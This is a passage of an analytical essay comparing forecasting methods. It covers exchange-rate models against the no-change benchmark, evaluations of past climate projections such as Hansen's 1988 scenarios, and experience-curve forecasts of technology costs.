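The theories made conflicting predictions about how interest rates affect a currency. In the Frenkel-Bilson model, prices adjust at once, and a high interest rate mainly reflects high inflation, which weakens the currency. In the Dornbusch-Frankel model, prices adjust slowly, so a high interest rate can mean that money is scarce, which attracts investors and strengthens the currency. The two models therefore give a₃ opposite signs. The Hooper-Morton model adds trade balances to the Dornbusch-Frankel model. Meteorologists, by contrast, agreed on which way a pressure difference pushes the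 air.

### The 1983 test

Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981. They forecast the dollar's value against the German mark, the Japanese yen, the British pound and a trade-weighted basket of currencies. They first estimated each model on the 45 months up to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added one month of data at a time, re-estimating every coefficient and forecasting again. The first twelve-month forecast, for November 1977, used coefficients estimated a year earlier but the actual money supplies, incomes and interest rates of November 1977.

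No model in the main comparison had a lower typical error than the no-change forecast at any horizon. The table gives figures for a variant in which Meese and Rogoff replaced money supplies with price levels because the American demand for money had become erratic. Errors are approximate percentages.

| Dollar against | Months ahead | No change | Frenkel-Bilson | Dornbusch-Frankel | Hooper-Morton |
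|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| Mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Yen | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Basket | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| Basket | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

Including the six-month forecasts, the no-change forecast beat the models in 35 of 36 comparisons and tied in the other. These comparisons are far from independent, because most of them include the same swings in the dollar. At twelve months, the models' skill ranges from −0.19 (Hooper-Morton on the basket) to −1.20 (Hooper-Morton on the pound).

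A few other variants did beat the benchmark. The Dornbusch-Frankel model cut the twelve-month error for the yen against the mark from 19.4 to 16.0 percent. But Meese and Rogoff tried so many variants that chance could have produced some wins. They claimed only that nothing else was reliably better than the no-change forecast, which typically missed the yen by 18 percent a year ahead. The alternatives they tested included the forward rate, which is the price at which traders agree today to exchange currencies later, and several methods of extrapolating past exchange rates.

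Economists had trusted these models because they fitted past data reasonably well, but the earlier studies had mostly tested each model on the same data they used to estimate it.

### Sampling error and unstable coefficients

Forty-five months is very little data for estimating up to seven coefficients, so the estimates could have been far off even if the equation was right. In *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested this possibility by taking plausible ranges for most of the coefficients from earlier research on money demand and prices. They tried a grid of combinations and estimated little more than the constant. No combination beat the no-change forecast at horizons under twelve months. Sampling error was therefore not the main problem, unless the true values lay outside the ranges economists considered plausible.

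Coefficients that change over time are harder to rule out. The 1970s brought two oil shocks, new trade patterns and changes in economic policy. But as Meese and Rogoff pointed out, unstable coefficients don't automatically explain the result. An equation with outdated coefficients makes errors, but it's not obvious why the no-change forecast, which ignores money, income and interest rates altogether, should do better.

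### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason to expect coefficients to shift, now known as the Lucas critique. A coefficient estimated under one policy partly reflects what people expected of that policy. When the policy changes, people revise their expectations and behave differently, so the old coefficient no longer applies.

*Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think* (Engel, Mark and West, 2008) describes how monetary policy can reverse the effect of inflation on a currency. In a traditional model with flexible prices, a rise in inflation weakens the currency. But if the central bank has a credible inflation target, traders expect it to respond with higher interest rates, and the currency strengthens on the news. An economist who estimated the effect of inflation before the target existed would then forecast a move in the wrong direction.

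Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because air responds to a pressure difference in the same way whatever a government announces. The critique is only that coefficients can shift, and it gives no estimate of how much. In the 1983 data, the no-change forecast was still more accurate than the models when Meese and Rogoff scored only the months after the United States changed its approach to intervening in currency markets in November 1978. This is a weak test of the critique, because the models' coefficients still came partly from data before the change.

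### How a correct model can lose

Under another explanation, the models could be correct and still fail to beat the no-change forecast. Traders already know the published figures on money, income and interest rates. If those figures implied that the dollar would fall 5 percent next month, traders would sell dollars today, and most of the fall would happen at once. The movements that remain come mostly from news, which by definition nobody can forecast.

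Engel and West turned this intuition into a theorem in 2005, and Engel and colleagues set it out with a worked example. It starts from the fact that people hold a currency partly for what it will be worth later:

rate today = (1 − b) × fundamental today + b × expected rate next month

The fundamental is a single number that combines money, income and the other causes, and b is a weight between 0 and 1. Next month's rate depends in the same way on the month after, so repeated substitution gives:

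rate today = (1 − b) × (x₀ + b·x₁ + b²·x₂ + …)

where x₀ is the fundamental today and x₁, x₂ and so on are its expected values in later months. This is a present-value model, like one that values a share by its expected future dividends. If b is 0.97 (an illustrative figure), today's fundamental gets only 3 percent of the weight, and about half of the weight falls on months almost two years away or more.

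Now suppose the fundamental has momentum, so that a fraction φ of each month's change carries over into the next month, plus some unpredictable news. The model then implies:

change in rate = [φ(1 − b) ÷ (1 − bφ)] × last month's change in fundamental + [1 ÷ (1 − bφ)] × news

With φ at 0.5 and b at 0.97, the first bracket is about 0.03 and the second about 1.9. After a 1 percent rise in the fundamental, a forecaster should expect the fundamental to rise another 0.5 percent but the exchange rate to rise only 0.03 percent, because traders priced in the rest of the effect when the news arrived.

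A forecaster who knew this model and its exact coefficients would have a skill, relative to the no-change forecast, of 0.25 at predicting the fundamental and about 0.0003 at predicting the exchange rate. Distinguishing 0.0003 from zero would take roughly a thousand years of monthly data. In practice, the forecaster would also have to estimate the coefficients, and estimating just one from 45 months of data adds about 2 percent to the squared error, some 70 times the possible gain. So a forecaster with the true theory would usually do worse than the no-change forecast.

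The result requires b to be close to 1 and changes in the fundamental to last. At b = 0.5, the best possible skill would be about 0.08, large enough to detect with a few decades of data. Engel and colleagues consider values of b near 1 plausible and conclude that beating a random walk (the no-change forecast) is too strict a test of an exchange-rate model.

The choice of benchmark also matters a great deal. The seasonal average used to judge weather forecasts ignores today's weather. A no-change forecast of an exchange rate is much harder to beat because today's rate already reflects the forecasts of everyone who trades the currency, including those who use structural models.

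### Rogoff's reply

Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, accepted that this might explain why economists can't predict exchange rates. But he argued that it doesn't explain the 1983 result, because he and Meese had used the actual later values of the inputs. In the equations they tested, expectations enter through the difference in interest rates, not through a sum of expected future values, since investors want more interest on a currency they expect to fall. Using the forecast month's actual interest rates therefore included that month's expectations too. If the equation still fitted badly, its coefficients must have been unstable, its form must have been wrong, or something else was wrong with it.

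Engel and colleagues also objected that a test with true inputs is arbitrary, because rearranging a model's equation can shrink its errors. Suppose a model sets the exchange rate, s, equal to x + u, where u is the error. Then s = ⅔s + ⅓(x + u) is also true, and an economist who puts the true value of s on the right-hand side gets errors a third as large. Rogoff answered that this mostly uses the exchange rate to explain itself, and that researchers can easily avoid the trick.

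Rogoff's argument seems stronger in this exchange. The present-value argument is a good reason not to expect short-range forecasts from any exchange-rate model, but it can't justify equations that fit badly even with the right inputs. The 1983 result is therefore evidence against those particular models, while a later failure to forecast is much weaker evidence.

Parts of the mechanism have better support. When a central bank's announcement leads markets to expect higher interest rates, the country's currency tends to rise, as the models imply. Rogoff calls this perhaps the models' most concrete success. But over the following months, other influences seem to outweigh the effect of interest rates.

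### Longer horizons

Exchange-rate models, unlike weather models, tend to gain skill at longer forecast horizons. This is probably partly because exchange rates tend to move toward purchasing power parity, the level at which goods cost the same in both countries. According to Rogoff, half of a gap from that level takes two to four years to close.

Suppose a currency is 20 percent too expensive, and half the gap closes in three years, entirely through changes in the exchange rate. The currency should then fall by about 0.4 percent in the first month and 4 percent in the first year. In the 1983 test, the mark typically moved about 3 percent over a month and 13 percent over a year. The predictable fall is thus about an eighth of a typical movement over one month and about a third over one year.

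Engel and colleagues found that models estimated on data from many countries together beat the no-change forecast at a horizon of 16 quarters. They added that this success might prove temporary, as earlier ones had. Rogoff noted that the models did much worse against a plain no-change forecast than against one that also extrapolates the average past trend.

Later studies found similar results. Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 forecast errors from about four decades of research. On average, the models' typical error was 1.042 times that of the no-change forecast. This ratio fell by about 2 percent with each extra year of forecast horizon. Models that used purchasing power parity had errors about 7 percent smaller than those of monetary models. Errors were about 5 percent larger with nonlinear methods than with simple linear equations, and about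 6 percent larger with systems of interlinked equations.

### Better fit since 1999

Exchange-rate equations now fit much better than they did in 1983. *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (Engel and Wu, 2025) relates monthly changes in the dollar to interest rates, inflation, the trade balance, and measures of financial risk and of the demand for safe, easily sold assets. For seven currencies, the equation accounted for 24 to 38 percent of the variation between 1999 and August 2023, compared with 5 to 14 percent for a nearly identical equation between 1973 and 1998. The earlier equation lacked the measure of demand for safe assets, but this does not explain the improvement, because the fit still rose almost without interruption when Engel and Wu dropped the measure throughout and moved a 20-year window forward through the data.

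Their explanation is close to the Lucas critique. Before the 1990s, they argue, central banks often raised interest rates too little when inflation rose. A currency could then fall simply because traders expected it to. New Zealand adopted an inflation target in 1990, Canada in 1991, Britain in 1992, and others followed. Policy became more predictable, and currencies began to respond to inflation and interest rates as theory predicts. After 1999, an extra percentage point of American inflation was associated with a dollar about 0.3 percent stronger that month. Before then, inflation had no detectable effect.

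Much else changed in the 1990s, so the timing alone proves little. Engel and Wu therefore compared countries whose central banks became credible at different dates, and found that the link between each currency and its supposed causes strengthened after that country's date. They also used reforms in neighbouring countries and trading partners to isolate changes in credibility that a country's own economy had not caused, and found the same result. The yen and the Swiss franc are exceptions. The equation accounts for only about a tenth of their movements, and some of its coefficients have the wrong sign. Engel and Wu attribute this to long periods of falling prices, official intervention in currency markets and both currencies' role as safe havens, which may be right but is hard to test with only two exceptions.

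Engel and Wu also repeated the 1983 test, using coefficients estimated from the previous 20 years and the true inputs for each month. In the mid-1990s, only the Canadian dollar equation was significantly better than no change, but by 2023 all seven were. The test favours the models in two ways. Its statistic allows for noise in the estimated coefficients, and Rogoff had noted in 2008 that a model can pass such a test even when its errors are larger than the benchmark's. Also, although the coefficients came from earlier data, economists added financial risk and the demand for safe assets to the list of causes after seeing how the dollar behaved in recent crises.

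Economists can now explain a fair part of the dollar's monthly movements after they happen, but they still cannot forecast them. Engel and Wu stress that the 1983 test measured only how well models fit past data. To use their equation to predict next month's exchange rate, a forecaster would first have to predict next month's interest rates and financial risk. Many of these inputs are market prices, or depend on them, and respond to the same news as the currency. With perfect inputs, an equation that explains a quarter of the variation would reduce a typical monthly error from 3 percent to 2.6 percent. With predicted inputs, the gain would be smaller and might disappear.

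### Inflation and the Phillips curve

Structural models of inflation have also lost to no-change forecasts. The standard one is the Phillips curve, in which inflation rises when unemployment is low because firms compete for workers and pass higher wages on in prices. In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian compared it with a naive forecast that inflation over the coming year would equal inflation over the past year. Engel and Wu report that past inflation had a lower squared error than a range of other predictors. Because of this result, they use the past year's inflation as the measure of expected inflation in their own structural model of exchange rates, which therefore includes a no-change forecast.

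A no-change forecast could predict inflation better than the Phillips curve does even if the Phillips curve is true. In a house with a perfect thermostat, the furnace burns harder on cold days and the indoor temperature never changes, so a record of the two would suggest that the furnace has no effect on the temperature. Similarly, if a central bank raises interest rates whenever low unemployment would otherwise push up prices, inflation will stay near its target and unemployment will stop predicting it. Better monetary policy may therefore have made the Phillips curve less useful for forecasting, even though it may also have made exchange-rate equations fit better.

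No-change forecasts miss every turning point. A rule that repeated the previous year's figure could not predict the sharp rise in US inflation in 2021, while a forecaster who reasoned about pandemic spending and supply shortages might have. But forecasts based on a mechanism can help at rare turning points and still be less accurate on average, if they also give false alarms in the many stable years.

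### Machine learning and flexible models

Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, cite studies in which machine-learning models improved forecasts of American inflation, particularly when the models had many predictors. In their own test, on the Canadian dollar, all five models did worse than the no-change forecast. They trained the models on past exchange rates, starting with 95 months of data, and forecast each of the 18 months to May 2026 one month ahead. The no-change forecast had a typical error of 1.58 Canadian cents per US dollar, compared with 1.97 for the best model, a linear regression, and 2.35 for the worst. The skills of those two models were −0.55 and −1.21.

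By Agyekum and colleagues' own figures, the linear regression's squared error was 55 percent larger than the no-change forecast's, so they can't be right that the regression significantly outperformed it. The test was also short, at eighteen months. But the models' loss is more telling because the data were monthly averages. Meese and Rogoff had explained that averaging makes successive changes in a random walk look related, so the data contained a pattern the models could have used. The models also contained no economics, so the test is better evidence about the benchmark than about structural models.

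In *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song (2025) used seven simple models based on interest rates, purchasing power parity, money, central-bank rules, and the prices of oil, gold and copper. They kept the economics of each model but let its coefficients stay constant, drift, jump to a new value or switch to zero. They then forecast the British pound up to twelve months ahead for 200 months between 2000 and 2017, using only inputs available when each forecast began.

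The models generally lost to the no-change forecast, as usual, when their coefficients were fixed. All seven beat it with flexible coefficients, producing smaller errors and better probability forecasts. The results for the yen and the Canadian dollar were similar. This supports the view that unstable coefficients were a large part of the original problem.

Letting coefficients switch to zero mattered a great deal, since a version whose coefficients could only drift gave worse probability forecasts than the benchmark. When every coefficient is zero, the model predicts no change, so part of the improvement comes from using the economics only in periods when it seems to work. Weather forecasters do something similar when they shrink a long-range forecast toward the seasonal average.

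These are the strongest results for structural models at short horizons, but in the record that Jackson and Magkonis compiled, complicated methods usually did worse. Fan and colleagues also designed their method long after the test period had ended, when economists had spent years studying how these exchange rates behaved. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on months after its publication.

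## Climate projections and the difference between wrong physics and wrong inputs

Exchange-rate models did badly even when economists supplied the true inputs. The most criticised climate projections predicted too much warming, but much of the error came from wrong assumptions about future greenhouse gas levels rather than from how the models calculated the resulting warming. How far that excuses the projections depends on what people needed them for.

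### Why decades are easier than months

Small errors in the starting state spoil a forecast of next month's weather, but the average temperature over decades depends mainly on how much energy the planet absorbs from the sun and how much it radiates to space. If it absorbs more than it radiates, it warms until the two balance again. An error in today's winds changes which days are stormy but hardly affects that balance.

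The climate also varies on its own. During El Niño, for example, the Pacific releases heat into the air. Hausfather (2026) estimated in *State of the climate* that the El Niño cycle raised the global average temperature by about 0.12 degrees Celsius in 2024 and lowered it by 0.05 degrees in 2025. These swings largely cancel out over time, while warming of 0.2 degrees per decade, roughly the rate since the 1970s, adds up to 0.6 degrees in 30 years. Warming is therefore easier to tell apart from natural variation over longer forecasts, although the inputs are harder to guess.

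A forcing is a change in the planet's energy balance caused by something outside the climate system, such as added greenhouse gases or a volcanic eruption, and is measured in watts per square metre. In testimony to the U.S. Senate (1989), NASA climate scientist James Hansen compared the forcing from 30 years of added gases to a 1.1-watt Christmas bulb shining on every square metre of the Earth, day and night. The Earth absorbs 238 watts per square metre, so this forcing equals about half a percent of the energy absorbed.

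Projected warming is then approximately:

warming = response per unit of forcing × change in forcing

Scientists usually state the climate's response to forcing as the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which is a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square meter. If a doubling causes 1.8 degrees of warming and forcing rises by 0.4 watts per decade (round figures), the planet warms by 1.8 × 0.4 ÷ 3.7, or about 0.19 degrees per decade. The response depends on physics, such as how clouds change and how fast the ocean takes up heat. The change in forcing depends mostly on what people burn and manufacture.

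The formula works only while forcing rises steadily, because the ocean delays warming. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, described the delay in its 1990 report. In a model that eventually warms by 4 degrees for each doubling of carbon dioxide, the warming at any date was about 66 percent of what the forcing 11 years earlier would eventually cause.

### Seventeen projections

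Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for early papers that projected both temperature and carbon dioxide. They found 14 projections in 11 papers and added those from the first three IPCC reports. They scored the fourth report, from 2007, separately because its record was too short.

Each of the 17 projections was compared with five temperature records, from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first. A projection counted as consistent if the 95 percent range for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. On temperature alone, ten projections were consistent, four overestimated warming and three underestimated it.

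Hausfather and colleagues then compared each projection's warming per unit of its own forcing with the observed warming per unit of forcing, using 1,000 estimates of the actual forcing. Fourteen projections were consistent with observations on this test, including five of the seven that had failed on temperature. One projection, from 1970, had passed on temperature but failed this test because its response to forcing was too strong.

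Several other projections from the 1970s had a milder form of the same fault. They included only carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small, and left out the ocean's delay of the warming, which made the response too strong. The two errors partly cancelled. The climate researcher Nic Lewis has pointed out that total forcing since 1970 grew more than 50 percent faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone, so a model that left out the rest needed an excessive response to match the observed warming.

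The average skill score was 0.69 on both tests. (These scores use unsquared errors, so they are lower than the formula used earlier for weather would give.) Allowing for forcing errors raised the scores of eight projections, lowered those of eight others and left one unchanged. The increase from ten matches to 14 therefore overstates the improvement. Uncertainty about past forcing also widens the margins, and one 1970 projection still counted as consistent although its response was off by about half.

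The benchmark for these scores was no change in temperature. That was a reasonable choice in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for some decades. This is the kind of case Yudkowsky had looked for, in which reasoning about changed causes pointed in the opposite direction from the trend, and the reasoning got the direction right. By 2001, the benchmark had become easy to beat because anyone could have extended the existing warming trend.

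### Hansen's 1988 projection

*Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, 1988) projected warming under three greenhouse gas scenarios. In Scenario A, emissions kept growing by 1.5 percent a year. In Scenario B, emissions stayed roughly constant, so the gases still accumulated. In Scenario C, drastic emissions cuts stopped the gases from accumulating further by 2000.

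The table compares the scenarios with what happened. The trends cover 1988 to 2017, and the observed trend comes from the average of the five records.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in 2017 (parts per million) | 410 | 403 | 368 | 407 |
| Warming per decade (°C) | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.12 | about 0.18 |
| Growth in forcing compared with observed | 97% faster | 27% faster | slower, almost none after 2000 | – |
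| Skill on temperature | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.66 | – |
| Skill on response | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.28 | – |

Scenario B had 54 percent too much warming and 27 percent too much forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's response was about 21 percent too strong. Inputs and response contributed about equally to the error. Some of the remaining 21 percent comes from the comparison, because the model temperatures are air temperatures everywhere, while the observations use water temperature at sea. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that this difference affects recent trends by about 7 percent.

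Scenario B's carbon dioxide assumption was nearly right. Its main input error was overestimating chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that also trap heat. Gavin Schmidt (2018), in *30 years after Hansen's testimony*, noted that Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs. Schmidt estimated that the excess CFCs account for almost all of Scenario B's excess forcing. CFCs mattered even more in Scenario A. McIntyre (2008), in *Hansen 1988*, calculated that they came to contribute nearly twice as much forcing as carbon dioxide in that scenario.

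This division of the error depends on how much forcing occurred, which is hard to measure, partly because nobody knows exactly how much sunlight pollution particles reflect. The website Skeptical Science put the excess forcing in Scenario B at only 5 to 10 percent. By that estimate, the model's response was about 30 percent too strong. Hansen's model eventually warmed by 4.2 degrees for each doubling of carbon dioxide, and the two estimates imply that about 3.6 or 3.2 degrees would have fitted better.

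The response depends partly on how quickly forcing changes, so it is not a pure measure of the physics either. All three scenarios came from the same model, yet its response looks somewhat too weak in Scenario A, too strong in B and far too strong in C. Much of this difference arises because the ocean delays warming, so temperature falls behind when forcing rises quickly and catches up when forcing levels off.

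### McKitrick's objections

Most of the excess forcing in Hansen's forecast came from CFCs and methane that never reached the air, so the error was mostly in the model's inputs. McKitrick and Christy (2018), in *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later*, acknowledged that Hansen had overestimated both gases. They still argued that nobody should adjust his forcing after the fact, because the model is supposed to convert gases into forcing and the carbon dioxide forecast was close. This would be a good objection if the model had converted the right amounts of gas into the wrong forcing.

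They also observed that Scenario C fitted the warming from 1982 to 2017 best, although actual greenhouse gases had kept rising. They suggested that the gases might have had very little effect after the 1990s. If so, warming should have stayed slow in later years. In 2018, Schmidt put the observed trend since 1984 at 0.19 degrees per decade, close to Scenario C's 0.16 and far below Scenario B's 0.28. With data through 2025, RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* gives an observed trend of 0.23, against 0.15 for C and 0.29 for B. The observed trend is now closer to B's, so the suggestion looks wrong.

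In 2020, McKitrick raised two statistical objections to the 17-projection study. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the early part of the record, and El Niño events affected it too. Removing both influences lowered the observed trend for 1988 to 2017 from 0.20 to 0.15 degrees per decade. Compared with that lower trend, Scenario B's response was nearly 50 percent too strong, even after the correction for forcing. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, but by his own test the two trends did not differ significantly. It also had less effect over other periods, leaving the trend from 1995 unchanged and slightly raising the trend from 2001.

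McKitrick also objected to relating forcing directly to temperature. Forcing rises without returning to any fixed trend line, while temperature, in his tests, fluctuates around a steady trend. Relating two such series directly can by chance produce a result that looks precise. He related their year-to-year changes instead, and the resulting ranges for the observed response included zero, negative values and implausibly high ones. He concluded that the records were too short to measure the response.

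However, this alternative has very little statistical power. If forcing rises by 0.04 watts in a year, the planet should warm by about 0.02 degrees. The El Niño cycle alone changed the global average temperature by about 0.17 degrees between 2024 and 2025. A method that uses only yearly changes would therefore give a very wide range even if the models were exactly right, and McKitrick acknowledged that it discards a lot of information. His objection is a good reason to distrust the narrow error margins behind "14 of 17", but it isn't evidence that the models' response was wrong.

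### A fair test or an excuse

Hansen stated his inputs in advance by publishing three scenarios, so it is fair to correct them. The correction must also apply to every projection, including those whose scores it lowers, as it did in the analysis by Hausfather and colleagues. A correction that only excused failures would have raised the average score.

The correction is harder to justify when a model leaves out a cause altogether. Most of the 1970s projections omitted methane, rather than assuming the wrong amount of it, so their mechanism was incomplete. Here the correction counts against the models because it shows that some good temperature forecasts were partly lucky.

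Rerunning the 1988 model with the actual greenhouse gas concentrations, as McIntyre suggested, would be a cleaner test. Dividing warming by forcing is a shortcut that works less well the more the assumed forcing path differs from the real one.

Whether the difference between wrong physics and wrong inputs mattered to someone who had to act in 1988 depends on the decision. An official deciding when a city would need to cope with a given amount of warming needed an unconditional forecast, which has to get both the inputs and the physics right. Scenario B implied 0.84 degrees of warming in 30 years, but at the observed rate that much warming takes about 46 years. An official who relied on Scenario B would have built too early, and learning later that the error came from the CFC inputs would not have helped.

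The choice of scenario made this worse. Hansen's paper called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible, but in his 1988 testimony to the U.S. Senate he described Scenario A as "business as usual", so a senator could easily have taken A as the forecast. Other projections had wrong inputs too. Most of those that Hausfather and colleagues examined overestimated future carbon dioxide, and forcing in the first IPCC report grew 55 percent too fast. When most errors are overestimates, a user should lower the next estimate rather than treat each error as bad luck.

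A government deciding whether to limit emissions needed to know how much warming a given cut would prevent. That depends on how strongly the climate responds to forcing, which the projection probably overstated by 10 to 30 percent. By this standard the projection was useful. In The Wall Street Journal in 2018, Patrick Michaels and Ryan Maue judged the raw forecasts and urged readers to reconsider environmental policy on that basis. Slower growth in forcing weakens the case for acting quickly, but it is weak evidence of how much warming each tonne of gas causes. Part of the slower growth also occurred because governments decided to phase out CFCs.

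### Observations through 2026

Later models have a mixed record. *Comparing climate models with observations* (Hausfather, republished by Skeptical Science in December 2025) compares three generations of models with observed warming since 1970. Models from about 2004 match the observed rate, those from about 2011 warm roughly 10 percent too fast, and those from about 2020 warm nearly 25 percent too fast. The newest group includes several models that respond unusually strongly to greenhouse gases. More elaborate physics has therefore not steadily improved simulations of global average warming.

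The ranking is different over the past 15 years, when the world warmed at about 0.4 degrees per decade. That is faster than in almost all runs of the two older generations of models and close to the average of the newest. Hausfather thinks natural variation probably caused part of this warming, because the period began with a strong La Niña, the cool phase of the Pacific cycle, and ended soon after an El Niño. He estimates that people are now causing about 0.27 degrees of warming per decade and considers it too early to say whether the models with a strong response were right.

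Inputs may again explain some of the difference. Countries have cut sulphur pollution, which reflects sunlight, and models project faster warming when that pollution falls while greenhouse gases keep rising. Berkeley Earth's *Global Temperature Report for 2025* concludes that the past warming rate no longer reliably predicts the future. If the acceleration lasts, reasoning about changed causes will again have done better than extending a trend.

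The record temperatures of 2026 are weaker evidence about the long-range projections than their size suggests. In November, Hausfather projected that the year would average about 1.52 degrees above pre-industrial levels, with a 67 percent chance of beating 2024. The European monitoring service Copernicus put the chance of matching or beating 2024 at about 20 percent, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). Most of that disagreement comes from using different temperature datasets. Late that month the world had its first full week above 2 degrees, as Baddour (2026) reported in *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week*. But a record El Niño was under way, and none of the long-range projections tried to predict its timing. The ten-year average is more informative. Forster (2026)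 put it at 1.26 degrees for 2016 to 2025 and attributed 1.24 degrees of that to people.

Scientists can also check an earlier step in the mechanism. If greenhouse gases are warming the planet, it should be absorbing more energy than it emits, and most of the surplus should be going into the ocean. Satellites and ocean thermometers both show this. Hausfather reports that the surplus rose from about 0.5 watts per square metre in the 2000s to about 1.25 over the past decade. These measurements confirm the direction of the mechanism, but they don't show how much of the recent warming came from faster-growing forcing and how much from a stronger response, because either could have increased the surplus.

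## When extending an exponential trend worked and when it did not

Global warming has recently outpaced its past trend, so extending that trend would have predicted too little warming. Extending trends has worked much better for technology costs. For energy technologies, forecasts that extended past cost curves were mostly more accurate than those of expert panels. But people use the word "trend" for forecasts that draw on very different amounts of causal knowledge, so this result does not necessarily count against forecasts based on mechanisms.

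If the number of bacteria in a flask has doubled every hour since morning, someone who has only the counts can fit a curve and extend it, which gives a fitted trend. Someone who also knows that each cell divides once an hour has a trend with a known cause. Someone who knows the division rate, how much sugar is in the flask and how much each cell eats has a full mechanism, and can calculate when the growth will stop. All three will make the same forecast for the next hour unless the sugar is about to run out.

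### Two formulas for falling costs

Gordon Moore, later the head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a steady pace. Researchers now use the name "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by about the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−gt)

Here g is the yearly rate of decline. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts it at about 10 percent for solar modules since 1980. This is a fitted trend, since its only input is the date.

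Wright's law, or the experience curve, replaces the date with the number of units ever made. Theodore Wright noticed the pattern in aeroplane manufacturing in 1936:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Every doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost per unit by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20 percent. Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000 units of a product, and each unit now costs $100. At 2,000 units the cost will be $80, at 4,000 units $64, and at 8,000 units about $51. Each doubling saves less money per unit than the last and takes twice as many additional units.

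Wright's law and Moore's law agree as long as cumulative production grows at a constant percentage rate. If it doubles every two years, the cost falls about 10.6 percent a year under both laws, from $100 to $51 after six years. But if production slows and each doubling takes five years, Wright's law gives about $77 after six years, while Moore's law still gives $51.

Researchers have had few chances to see Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts, because the two agree when cumulative production grows exponentially. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies studied. For solar modules, a typical case, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated that cumulative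 production grew about 37 percent a year and that each doubling cut the price by 23 percent. Together these figures imply that the price fell about 11 percent a year, which matches the measured trend.

Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established a causal link behind Wright's law, which is usually explained by people getting better at making things with practice. Research and bigger factories also reduce costs, and cheaper products sell more, so some of the causation runs from cost to production. A forecaster can mostly ignore this if everything in the market continues as before. But a government that subsidises solar panels to make them cheaper needs to know the cause, because the policy works only if extra production lowers the cost.

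Forecasters must also decide whose production to count, which is another case of choosing a reference class. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 paper on electrolysers (machines that split water to make hydrogen), found that this kind of choice can change a forecast substantially even if the assumed fall in cost per doubling stays the same. Suppose that fall is 20 percent, makers of a new design have built 1 gigawatt, the whole industry has built 10, and the next 7 will all be of the new design. If forecasters count only the new design, production doubles three times and the predicted cost falls by 49 percent. If they count the whole industry, production grows by about three quarters of a doubling and the predicted cost falls by 16 percent.

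### Tests on past data

For each past date, Nagy and colleagues fitted six formulas to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law did nearly as well. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison. As with exchange rates, how well a formula fitted past data was a poor guide to how well it would forecast.

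Farmer and Lafond tested Moore's law on its own, with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. They looked up to 20 years ahead and based each forecast on only six years of data. They wanted to answer sceptics who ask how anyone knows that a trend will continue. Trends did sometimes break, but not often or sharply enough to ruin the forecasts, and the errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

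Their version of Moore's law is a no-change forecast with a fixed percentage fall in price added each year. Rogoff's remarks imply that adding the past trend made no-change forecasts of exchange rates less accurate. One likely reason for the difference is that traders sell a currency as soon as they expect it to fall, so its price drops immediately, whereas nobody can buy next year's cheaper solar panels today.

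A serious weakness of these tests is that they provide little evidence about how often a young technology with a promising early trend goes on to disappoint. The costs of all 53 technologies had improved significantly over the whole record, and the data came from published studies of experience curves and similar sources. The tests of Wright's law were also conditional, because Lafond and colleagues supplied the actual later production, much as Meese and Rogoff had supplied the actual later interest rates. Even with this information, Wright's law only slightly outperformed Moore's law.

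*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked two kinds of forecast against actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies: nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser. The first kind came from structured surveys in which experts had given ranges for future costs. The second came from four models based on Moore's or Wright's law, using data up to various past dates.

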